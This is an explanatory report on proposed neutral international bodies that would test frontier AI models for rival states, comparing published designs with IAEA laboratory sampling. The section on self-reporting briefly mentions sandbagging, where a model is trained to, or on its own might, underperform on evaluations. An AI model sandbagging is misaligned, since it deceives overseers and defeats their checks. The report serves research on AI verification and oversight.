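# Neutral international bodies that would test frontier AI models for rival states

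## Why rival states might let a third party test their models

A neutral testing body would be an international agency or other third party that tests the most capable AI models of states that do not trust each other and tells those states only as much about the results as they have agreed to share. Researchers have published several designs, often using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, as a precedent. As of December 2026, no such body exists.

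Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, and only a small number of companies can build them. In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a state cannot lend its model to a rival, even briefly, and be sure that the rival has not kept a copy.

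### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks are among the most concrete. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses that an attacker has to work through in sequence. AISI starts a model at the point of entry and records how far it gets without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all of them in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model at the time averaged 16.

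Those figures also show that a single run is weak evidence of what a model can do. If a model's true success rate is three in ten, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who runs it three times still has about a one in three chance of never seeing it succeed (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Repeated runs are one part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. AISI plots the steps a model completes against the tokens it uses (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The opposite error is less likely, because even good elicitation cannot give a model abilities it lacks.

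The result of a test also depends on which version of the model the tester gets. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks. A test of the public version largely measures these refusals. A government with control over the model could have them removed, so a rival government would want to know what the model can do without them.

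AISI tests models this way. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in, on which the institute ran OpenAI's models with their cyber protections disabled. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

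A result like this has consequences only if someone has already set a capability threshold, an agreed level of ability at which some duty or response begins. OpenAI has set its own thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from deploying a model at the lower "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires protections during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the first model to do so.

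### Two states and their secrets

Suppose a company in state A has a new frontier model. A's rival, state B, wants to know whether the model can break into hardened networks unaided, and A has the same worry about B's models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that countries might want to evaluate each other's models to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly or to establish some particular quality of a model.

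The easiest course is for A to test its own model and announce the result. Scher and Thiergart think states could arrange this within a year, but that it would provide very little confidence on its own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise treats self-reporting as no replacement for outside checks. B cannot tell from the outside whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Without lying, A could run a real test with little elicitation and publish the low score. Its developer could also train the model to underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging, and Scher and Thiergart add that a model might do this on its own.

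State B might ask to test state A's model itself, but this risks exposing one side's secrets. If A hands over the weights, B has a copy of A's most advanced technology. If B's inspectors work inside A's data centre with access to the code, they may learn how A builds its models. If B sends its test to A instead, A can train the model to do badly on those tasks, and a good test of weapons-related knowledge would also give A a fair idea of what B's specialists know. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, calls the general problem a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which states may resist checks that leak strategically sensitive information, even information as basic as the location of their computers.

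B can learn about A's models without A's help, but each method leaves gaps. If A's developer publishes a model's weights, B can download the model and test it at home. If the developer only sells access over the internet, B can test the public version, but that version refuses some requests. B cannot test a model that A keeps for internal use. Scher and Thiergart also consider espionage, including stealing a model to evaluate it, and inferring a model's abilities from its effects on the economy. They caution that two of the most important uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and developing further AI, may be hard to detect.

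This mutual suspicion already shapes relations between the United States and China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, says that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on US companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in safety pledges that no outsider has verified. Dong is not a neutral observer, since the same article describes American safety terms as tools of industrial policy. But Scher and Thiergart, who take a technical approach and work at a US research institute, describe much the same deadlock. Dong argues that verification should not wait for trust. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections because the two sides trusted each other so little.

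Commercial rivals in the same country face a milder version of the problem. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's models, and that even this plan covered only models already open to the public.

### What a third party would do

A neutral testing body would stand between rival states A and B so that neither had to handle the other's secrets. A, the submitting state, would have its developer make the model available under agreed conditions, which need not include handing over the weights. The body's staff would test the model using an agreed amount of elicitation, then record their finding and how sure they are of it. They would report to B, the receiving state, with either a threshold verdict, which reveals only whether the model crossed the agreed line, or detailed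 findings with scores, methods and transcripts. The states would then decide how to respond. B's models would go through the same steps, with A as the receiving state.

A would mainly gain the equivalent report on B's models. It may also want to prove its own restraint, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists as a use of verification, along with detecting and deterring violations. The bargain is less attractive to a state that is far ahead. Scher and Thiergart concede that if the United States could hold its lead through chip export controls and very strong protection of model weights, it might be able to control frontier development through domestic regulation without needing international cooperation, at least for a while.

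Even if both states were willing, a third party would solve only part of the problem. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in testing across borders: confirming that the tester has the right model, keeping both sides' information secure, and making the tests effective. A neutral body helps most with security, if both states trust it, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that such a body may be hard to find. The board sees this as a reason to look at hardware that could do some of the third party's work. With confidential computing, one state's model and the other's test would run together inside a protected part of a chip, using code that both sides had reviewed, and each side would learn only the final result. The board doubts that this protection would hold against every state-level attacker.

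Neutrality does not improve the tests. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models reach the top of the scale on existing tests, testers leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate from one date means little for a system that keeps changing. AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it. If an international body spent several years negotiating a test, it could be obsolete by the time it was ready.

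### Measuring, judging and responding

The jobs of inspector, court and enforcer can be split among different parties instead of all going to the neutral testing body. The choice affects how much power states would hand over.

Measuring means establishing what a model did under stated conditions, for example that it broke into a given network in 12 runs out of 12. Judging means deciding whether a state has met its obligations, and the measurement is rarely enough to settle that. An agreement might allow a model above the threshold if its developer keeps it under strict security, so a positive test result would not be a violation in that case. Responding means choosing what to do next, from asking for an explanation to restricting trade.

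The jobs were partly separated in the Astra case. AISI tested the models and said that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but OpenAI made the rating itself. Some judgement was unavoidable, because the threshold refers to many real systems and AISI had tested the models on one simulated network. OpenAI also chose the response, which included limits on who could use the model's most powerful cyber tools, as described in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, an advisory group recommends protections, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

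Who judges compliance is a much more delicate question between rival states than for a company, which might be left to judge itself under rules it wrote. The literature often leaves this judgment to the states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), for instance, defines verifiability as the extent to which the states in an agreement "can determine whether other states are complying". Under that definition, a neutral testing body would supply evidence, and governments would use it to decide whether other states were complying.

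### Institutes, panels and chip monitors

Several existing or proposed institutions resemble a neutral testing body without being one. The closest are the national institutes that test models for their own governments. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Britain's AISI fits the description slightly less well, because it tests American models. But it does so with the developers' cooperation, in a country allied with theirs, and it answers only to the British government. China is not obliged to believe its results or to submit a Chinese model for testing.

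Washington and Beijing also could not simply put their national testers in touch with each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single US institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that a classified process for cyber evaluations, begun under an executive order of June 2026, is still voluntary and incomplete. In China, too, responsibility is spread across ministries and agencies.

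A scientific panel works from evidence that others have published. The United Nations has one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Such a panel can help governments agree on what the risks are, but it does not test one state's closed models on behalf of a rival.

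Other proposals would monitor computing power. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the amount of computation in any training run and verify the cap by tracking chips.

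Monitoring chips and testing models would provide different information. The amount of computation behind a model is only a rough proxy for what the model can do, and it becomes a worse one as developers find more efficient methods. But a testing body can evaluate only the models that a state submits. If A trained a second, stronger model in secret, evaluating the first would not reveal it, but monitoring A's chips and their workloads might. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat monitoring chips and authenticating evaluations as separate goals, each with its own methods.

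The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than this. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported. Two months later, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three approaches that the two countries could combine, based on oversight, on technical proof and on infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

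## Published designs for an international testing and certification body

Calls for an international agency to inspect AI became common in mid-2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists academics, companies, governments, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General among those who wanted something like the IAEA, but notes that nobody had a substantive plan at the time. Researchers have since written several. They disagree mainly about whether the international body should test models itself or check the work of each country's own testers, which determines how much a state would learn about a rival's model.

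### Four kinds of institution

In an early paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues listed eight jobs that international bodies might do, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped the jobs into four model institutions. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities. A second, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would spread access to advanced systems, mainly to countries that lack them. A third, an AI Safety Project, would give researchers the models and computing power they need for safety work.

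Of the institutions Ho and colleagues propose, only the Advanced AI Governance Organization resembles a neutral testing body. It would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance by conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences. Their table of functions lists monitoring as "maybe" where the goal is safe development, but "yes" where the goal is to manage geopolitical risk, as it would be for two rival states. They warn in a footnote that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult. They hope that major powers might still share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. They leave open whether the organization should be new or grow out of an existing one.

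### Certifying countries

Some of the same researchers soon published a much fuller plan. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their systems of regulation, rather than companies or models.

The organization would first work out minimum standards with national regulators. Each state would write the standards into its own law and enforce them through its own regulator. The organization would then check whether the state had passed the laws and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. The check would probably also cover results, much as the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, scores countries on 11 outcomes.

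Models would be tested inside each state. In Trager and colleagues' version, a company would need a licence for any model whose training took more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The company would tell its regulator in advance what data, training procedures and chips it planned to use, and the company or a third party would evaluate the model's risks. AI companies and large data centres would also need licences, and a data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company. The 10²⁴ threshold is dated, since Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took twenty times as many operations, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to keep adjusting it.

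Certified states would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues consider requiring states to adopt these bans as a condition of certification. International penalties are often weak because each government would rather leave another to punish the offender. If the bans were already in domestic law, a government would need to spend political effort to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues concede that this requirement would make the system harder to start, and that the system might unravel if a few large markets left.

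These designs take the idea largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the state's level of compliance. It cannot ground aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of the international standards. China and the European Union have related rules.

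Under this plan, state B would learn that its rival, state A, had suitable laws and a capable regulator, but not whether A's newest model could break into hardened networks. The plan also excludes any AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues defend this exclusion by arguing that private companies do most frontier development and that military arms control will be slower.

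Trager and colleagues allow for some direct monitoring. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. They think this would mostly suit smaller and poorer states, which could avoid the cost of building their own agency. They also raise the possibility of making direct monitoring a condition of trade, but expect that this would be controversial and might make certification less attractive.

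### National testers under an international check

Chinese and Western scientists arrived at a similar division of work at a 2024 meeting in Venice. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that the Safe AI Forum organises. Gardels reprints the scientists' statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Participants in the series include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu.

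Under the Venice statement, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, such as replicating autonomously or enabling someone to build weapons of mass destruction. Early-warning thresholds would mark the level of ability at which a model might be nearing a red line. Models below that level would need only limited testing. For models above it, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the probability of harm is low. A state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The scientists wanted safety cases because they thought testing gives only a rough picture of a model.

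The international body would bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including a register of models. Over time it could also verify that states were enforcing their domestic rules, with market access as the incentive. The signatories describe this as an initial mechanism and say that states will eventually have to go further. Their agreement is evidence that experts on both sides can accept such an arrangement, although it doesn't bind either government.

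Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and drafted a "conditional AI safety treaty" that gives national testers more power. Safety institutes such as Britain's AISI would set a threshold for training computation and evaluate every model above it, at intervals during development and with access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private firms could audit each developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it could be effective only if both the United States and China were members.

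The treaty relies on institutes accepting each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive evaluations only on models from its own jurisdiction, because these tests require deep access and security clearances. In that case, American and Chinese institutes would each run these tests on their own country's models, and each government would have to trust the results from the other's institute. At the time of writing, China had no official national institute, though Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. They suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they make this optional and discuss it for chips and data centres, not for evaluations.

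An international auditor would also need national tests to audit, and many countries have few. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions in its sample provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow an independent third party (some provisions offer a choice). Where outsiders have a role, they tend to start at certification, after the developer has finished most of its work. An international certificate for a jurisdiction that relies on self-assessment would mostly be an endorsement of companies' reports about themselves.

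### Inspecting companies and data centres

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would inspect more directly than Trager and colleagues' organization. It would monitor companies and facilities rather than mainly states, although Belfield regards the difference as a matter of degree. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology.

The agency would develop in five phases:

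1. National safety institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes build up their international network, share data and test models together.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to turn common practice into common standards.
4. Monitoring begins with a comparison of companies' publications against regulations and independent findings, along with trials of remote cryptographic monitoring.
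5. Auditors visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chip features that support monitoring.

National institutes would therefore do most of the model testing for a long time. Belfield expects them to share their results at least confidentially with partners, and probably to publish them with some details removed. Participating states might eventually also let the agency's own auditors run evaluations at data centres. Even then, Belfield describes the purpose as checking whether facilities and processes meet international standards, which falls short of telling one state what another's model can do.

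The first two phases have partly happened. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI now test frontier models, and ten countries and the European Union have formed a network of institutes. China was not on Belfield's list of members. The AI summits also had two tracks, a larger one that included China and a smaller one for American allies. If the agency grew out of the network, China would have good reason to see it as an institution of its rivals.

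The proposed penalty has a similar problem. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield would build this ban on existing export controls, and Ho and colleagues note that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using such controls against China in 2023. The threat could work well on a country that depends on imported chips, but it gives China no comparable way to pressure the United States.

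Belfield also answers critics who say software is too intangible for nuclear-style inspection. Training a frontier model requires enormous, expensive equipment, so inspectors can monitor the training even if they cannot inspect the finished model in the same way. This is a good argument that training can be monitored, but it does not help with testing the finished model. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

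*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA depends on the consent of states and cannot enforce its findings alone, and that an AI version would face the same limits. The nuclear system took decades to build, and Belfield allows "years or decades" for the AI institutions. Robinson (2025), as summarised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), wants the United Nations to convene an agency and the United States and China to start negotiating immediately, so that an initial version could exist by 2028.

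### One international developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI, which would remove the need to test a rival's models. Everyone else would have to keep their training runs below a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and would verify each other's enforcement. Export controls would cut off the supply of AI chips to states that did not join or broke the rules.

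Hausenloy and colleagues reject plans that rely on evaluating a finished model. They argue that a system could improve rapidly during training, so overseers need to monitor the whole run and be able to abort it. This objection is serious if training itself could cause a disaster, because a test at the end would come too late. But a test of the finished model would still be useful to a rival government that wants to know what the model can do. The conditional treaty partly answers the objection, since its institutes would evaluate models during development.

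MAGIC would still have to test its own models, and Miotti and Wasil (2023) suggest in *Taking control* that it could develop evaluations. Member states would have some reason to trust the results if their own scientists worked there. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that broad participation conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries could join the moratorium while only a few took part in the most advanced research. They propose a neutral site, such as Singapore, because it has strong relationships with both the United States and China. They do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or which laws would enforce it.

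### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals from 2026 focus on how outsiders could check what developers and states claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for third-party audits of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. A neutral auditor could confirm that rival states were all keeping their shared commitments. The audits would also cover a developer's defences against theft, which matter to a rival state because a dangerous model could end up with a third party hostile to both states. The paper presents audits as a possible foundation for later treaties.

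*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an international authority with its own inspectors, but they would look for forbidden research. The paper lists 28 types of mechanism for finding such research and leaves it to the international agreement to define what is forbidden. It builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would restrict both dangerous research and the scale of training.

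Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that frontier development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact could set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without requiring the two countries to trust each other. But a warning sign is much like a capability threshold, so someone both sides believe would have to establish that a model had reached it.

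Shih and colleagues ask how to turn a governance goal into a claim concrete enough to check. For example, "our models are safe" is too vague, but a tester can confirm or refute "this model failed to break into this network in 12 attempts with this budget." They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which they regard as complementary. The Venice scientists had made a comparable list in 2024 of independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips. They had also recommended that countries develop and stress-test verification methods together so that the methods would earn global trust, and Shih and colleagues take up this idea for the United States and China.

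Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, two of the November 2026 paper's twelve authors, had also worked on the 2023 plan to certify jurisdictions. The newer approach is compatible with that plan but does not depend on it, because an international agency, a national institute or a private auditor could each check a well-defined claim.

### The designs compared

The table covers the five designs that give the clearest account of who would do what.

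| Design | What outsiders examine | Who tests the models | Who learns the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2023) | A state's laws and its ability to enforce them | Companies or third parties, under a national regulator | Other states learn whether the state has a certificate | Loss of trade in AI products and inputs |
| MAGIC (2023) | Whether states enforce the limit on training | MAGIC, for its own models | Member states verify one another's enforcement | Loss of access to AI chips |
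| Venice statement (2024) | Whether states apply agreed safety measures | Developers and independent auditors | Domestic authorities; the international body checks their rules | Possible loss of market access |
| International AI Agency (2024) | Companies' and data centres' compliance with standards | National institutes at first, perhaps the agency later | Partner governments and probably the public | No imports of the most advanced chips |
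| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | Chips and data centres, possibly through international inspectors | National institutes | The institutes, which would need to accept each other's results | States must ensure that development pauses |

None of these designs gives an international staff the main job of testing American and Chinese models for the other side. They include direct testing only as an optional service for weaker regulators or as a late stage in the body's development. The designs are mostly meant to make AI development safer everywhere, and a state can contribute to that by regulating its own companies well. Informing a suspicious rival about a particular model is a narrower task that needs a different balance of cost, secrecy and trust.

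### Testing models or auditing the testers

Other industries already separate testing from the supervision of testers. Trager and colleagues cite sustainable forestry, where more than forty organisations certify wood producers and one accreditation body oversees the certifiers. A neutral body could likewise leave the testing of AI models to national institutes and examine how the institutes work.

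In a worldwide system, auditing national institutes' tests would probably be cheaper than testing models directly, because the international body could use the institutes' staff and equipment and would need far fewer specialists. The saving is less obvious in a system covering only the United States and China. Belfield thinks international governance could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies, so a direct tester would have few clients. Running a test can also be cheap compared with designing one, as AISI's hardest range showed. An auditor would avoid much of that design work, though it would still need people who could recognise a badly designed test.

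The main argument for auditing is that it helps protect technical secrets. Trager and colleagues think these secrets would probably spread if an international body scrutinised the most advanced firms, because its staff would need to see how developers build their systems. They point to the IAEA, which states are believed to have used to discover technological secrets. Their plan leaves the scrutiny of each company to its own government, but a standard can still reveal information. For example, if a regulator lowered a computing threshold after a tenfold gain in efficiency, rivals could guess that someone had made a breakthrough.

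This argument is stronger against a full safety review than against a capability test. To find out whether a model can break into a network, a tester has to run it but does not have to learn how the company trained it. Trager and colleagues themselves say that some standards for dangerous abilities may require little proprietary knowledge. But drawing out a model's full abilities can require more access. Scholefield and colleagues describe tests in which auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity or train it further. The submitting state may therefore have to expose more if the receiving state wants greater certainty that a low score is genuine.

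Auditing also puts government secrets at risk. To judge whether a national institute had tested a model properly, auditors would need to see its test tasks, settings and at least some transcripts, which would reveal some of what the state's specialists know. A state might prefer inspections of its rival's company to audits of its own security agencies.

Procedures can help in both cases. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider information from national intelligence services. It let only a few staff see this information, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished breaches. States could also brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues expect similar measures to ease the problem for AI without solving it, since states at the frontier would still withhold some information. MAGIC would need even stronger protection, because its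 facilities would hold all of the most advanced models and a single breach could expose them.

Aviation is a poor comparison for trust between rivals. Most governments want to know if their own aircraft are unsafe, and a crash is hard to hide. But a government with a powerful cyber model may benefit if its rival underestimates the model. It could have excellent laws and a well-staffed institute, pass every audit, and still order a weak test of that model. Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They also quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to a lift company's and doubted that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift would be as credible.

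When an international body tests a model itself, the receiving state no longer has to rely on its rival's institute. The state must still trust that the body's staff are honest and that the developer supplied the right model. An auditor could offer some of the same assurance by attending national tests or repeating a sample of them, which would make it partly a tester. That supports Belfield's view that auditing and testing bodies lie on a spectrum.

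Jurisdictional certification seems better for a broad regime in which most members want their own companies to be safe. It would leave two rivals unsure whether a specific model had crossed a line, which is what they most need to know. To find out, they would need outside staff with some access to the model, though they could limit what the staff reported. They could also use both systems. Trager and colleagues already envisage separate standards for a smaller group of states alongside global ones, although they have allies in mind.

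### Questions most designs leave blank

Most of the designs give more detail about what happens to a state that fails than about what its rivals would be told. The International AI Organization would issue a certificate, and Belfield's institutes would share test results with their partners. Neither design specifies whether a hostile government should learn only if a model crossed a threshold or should receive detailed findings. That choice affects how much a state risks by taking part.

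The designs also give little detail on how hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities. Without rules on elicitation and on removing a model's refusals, a weak test could satisfy the agreement. Checking that an evaluation was genuine is a separate technical problem.

The published designs also leave open how to resolve disagreements between testers. The conditional treaty would pause development if "AISIs" found an unacceptable risk, but Scholefield and colleagues do not say what would happen if the American institute found one in a Chinese model and the Chinese institute did not. They also do not explain what evidence would end a pause. Trager and colleagues discuss options for a governing board's membership and voting rules, including reserved seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, but leave the choice to the founders. *Verification methods for international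 AI agreements* (2024) lists the core powers and decisions of an international AI body as subjects for future work.

The designs do not connect chip monitoring with model testing. The chip monitoring in Belfield's plan and in the conditional treaty is partly meant to catch unreported training. Its results would have to reach whoever tests the models, and the designs do not explain how the testers would confirm that the model they were given came from the training run the monitors observed.

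## How the IAEA's laboratories analyse samples for states that distrust each other

The IAEA's laboratory work is a closer model for a neutral AI testing body than the inspections or political standing that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually borrow. The IAEA takes a sample from one state, sends parts of it to laboratories in other states, and reports its conclusions to governments that may be hostile to one another.

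The IAEA collects two main kinds of sample for safeguards, the inspections and measurements it uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear material samples are small amounts of a plant's own uranium or plutonium, which the agency uses to check the state's accounts of what it holds. Environmental samples are mostly dust, which may contain traces of material or activities the state never declared.

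### From a cotton cloth to a conclusion

Suppose a state declares that one of its plants enriches uranium only for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of atom) that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons need a much higher share than most power stations do. If the plant had secretly enriched uranium for weapons, a few particles of it would probably remain on the plant's surfaces. In the IAEA's 2017 article *Swipe Check*, the head of the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory compares such a plant to a kitchen, where some dust remains however well people clean.

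IAEA staff prepare the sampling kit in a clean room, packing two pairs of latex gloves, 6 to 10 cotton swipes and some zip-lock bags. An inspector the agency has designated for that country opens the kit only at the sampling location, because stray dust on a swipe could lead to a false accusation. The inspector wipes surfaces in several places, puts each swipe in its own bag, and places the bags and paperwork in a larger one. Staff then carry the larger bag by hand or ship it securely to the agency's laboratories (Jennifer Wagman, *Life cycle of a sample*, IAEA infographic, 2022).

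Staff at those laboratories, in Seibersdorf near Vienna, screen the cloths for radioactivity and identify the main elements on them. They also replace the names of the country and the site with a code, so that the analysts who make the detailed measurements do not know where the dust came from.

The agency uses two methods of detailed analysis, often in parallel at separate laboratories. Every sample undergoes particle analysis, which measures the isotopes in individual specks a few thousandths of a millimetre across. According to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, this method can show how enriched the uranium is, whether it has been in a reactor, what process produced it and how old it is. Bulk analysis measures all the material on a cloth together. It is more sensitive but gives only an average, so one highly enriched speck could go unnoticed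 among thousands of ordinary ones.

The laboratories upload their measurements to a secure database, and IAEA analysts compare them with the state's declaration. A group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists then considers the measurements alongside the agency's other information about the state, including satellite images and trade data. Outside laboratories report isotope measurements but take no part in deciding whether the state broke its obligations.

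The IAEA words its conclusions carefully. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful activities. For another 92 states, it drew this conclusion only about the material they had declared.

### Laboratories in rival states

*The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* puts Seibersdorf's capacity at no more than 20% of the environmental samples. Laboratories elsewhere analyse the rest, as members of the Network of Analytical Laboratories. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 26 qualified laboratories belonging to the European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

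Some of these laboratories are also close to their governments' weapons programmes. One of the two British laboratories described by UKNNL (2026), the UK's national nuclear laboratory, is at AWE Aldermaston, which develops and makes Britain's nuclear warheads. A state might well object to sending its dust to a rival's weapons establishment. The code that hides each sample's origin partly addresses this objection, though an analyst who found an unusual mixture of isotopes might still guess where the sample came from. Even so, a government that wanted to falsify one country's results would first have to identify that country's samples.

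In 2024 the IAEA collected 633 environmental samples, which its own and outside laboratories analysed as 1,240 subsamples. It also collected 582 nuclear material samples to check states' accounts and 99 to identify materials. The Seibersdorf laboratories analysed most of the nuclear material samples. In 2023 the agency collected 600 environmental samples and 565 nuclear material samples.

### Checking the measurements

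The agency checks laboratories' results in several ways. Analysts calibrate their instruments with reference materials, whose composition other specialists have certified. If an instrument's reading differs from the certified value, the analysts know how much to correct it. Member states provide some of these materials.

The IAEA also hides control samples, whose correct results it already knows, among the coded samples it sends out. The laboratory can't take special care with the controls because it doesn't know which samples they are. This helps the agency detect careless work and makes cheating riskier, since a laboratory that falsified results at random might falsify one for a control. In regular comparison exercises, several laboratories use the main techniques on comparable material, and the agency looks for any whose results differ from the others.

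The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) is a public standard for judging whether a measurement error is acceptable. It sets out how precise measurements should be, so inspectors, plant operators, states and laboratories can all compare their own performance with the same figures. A state that disputes a result can therefore argue about a published number instead of the agency's good faith. A network of more than 100 experts supports the regular revisions, according to *International Target Values*, a paper on the review process.

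The precision the agency needs depends on how much missing material would matter. The agency measures this in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

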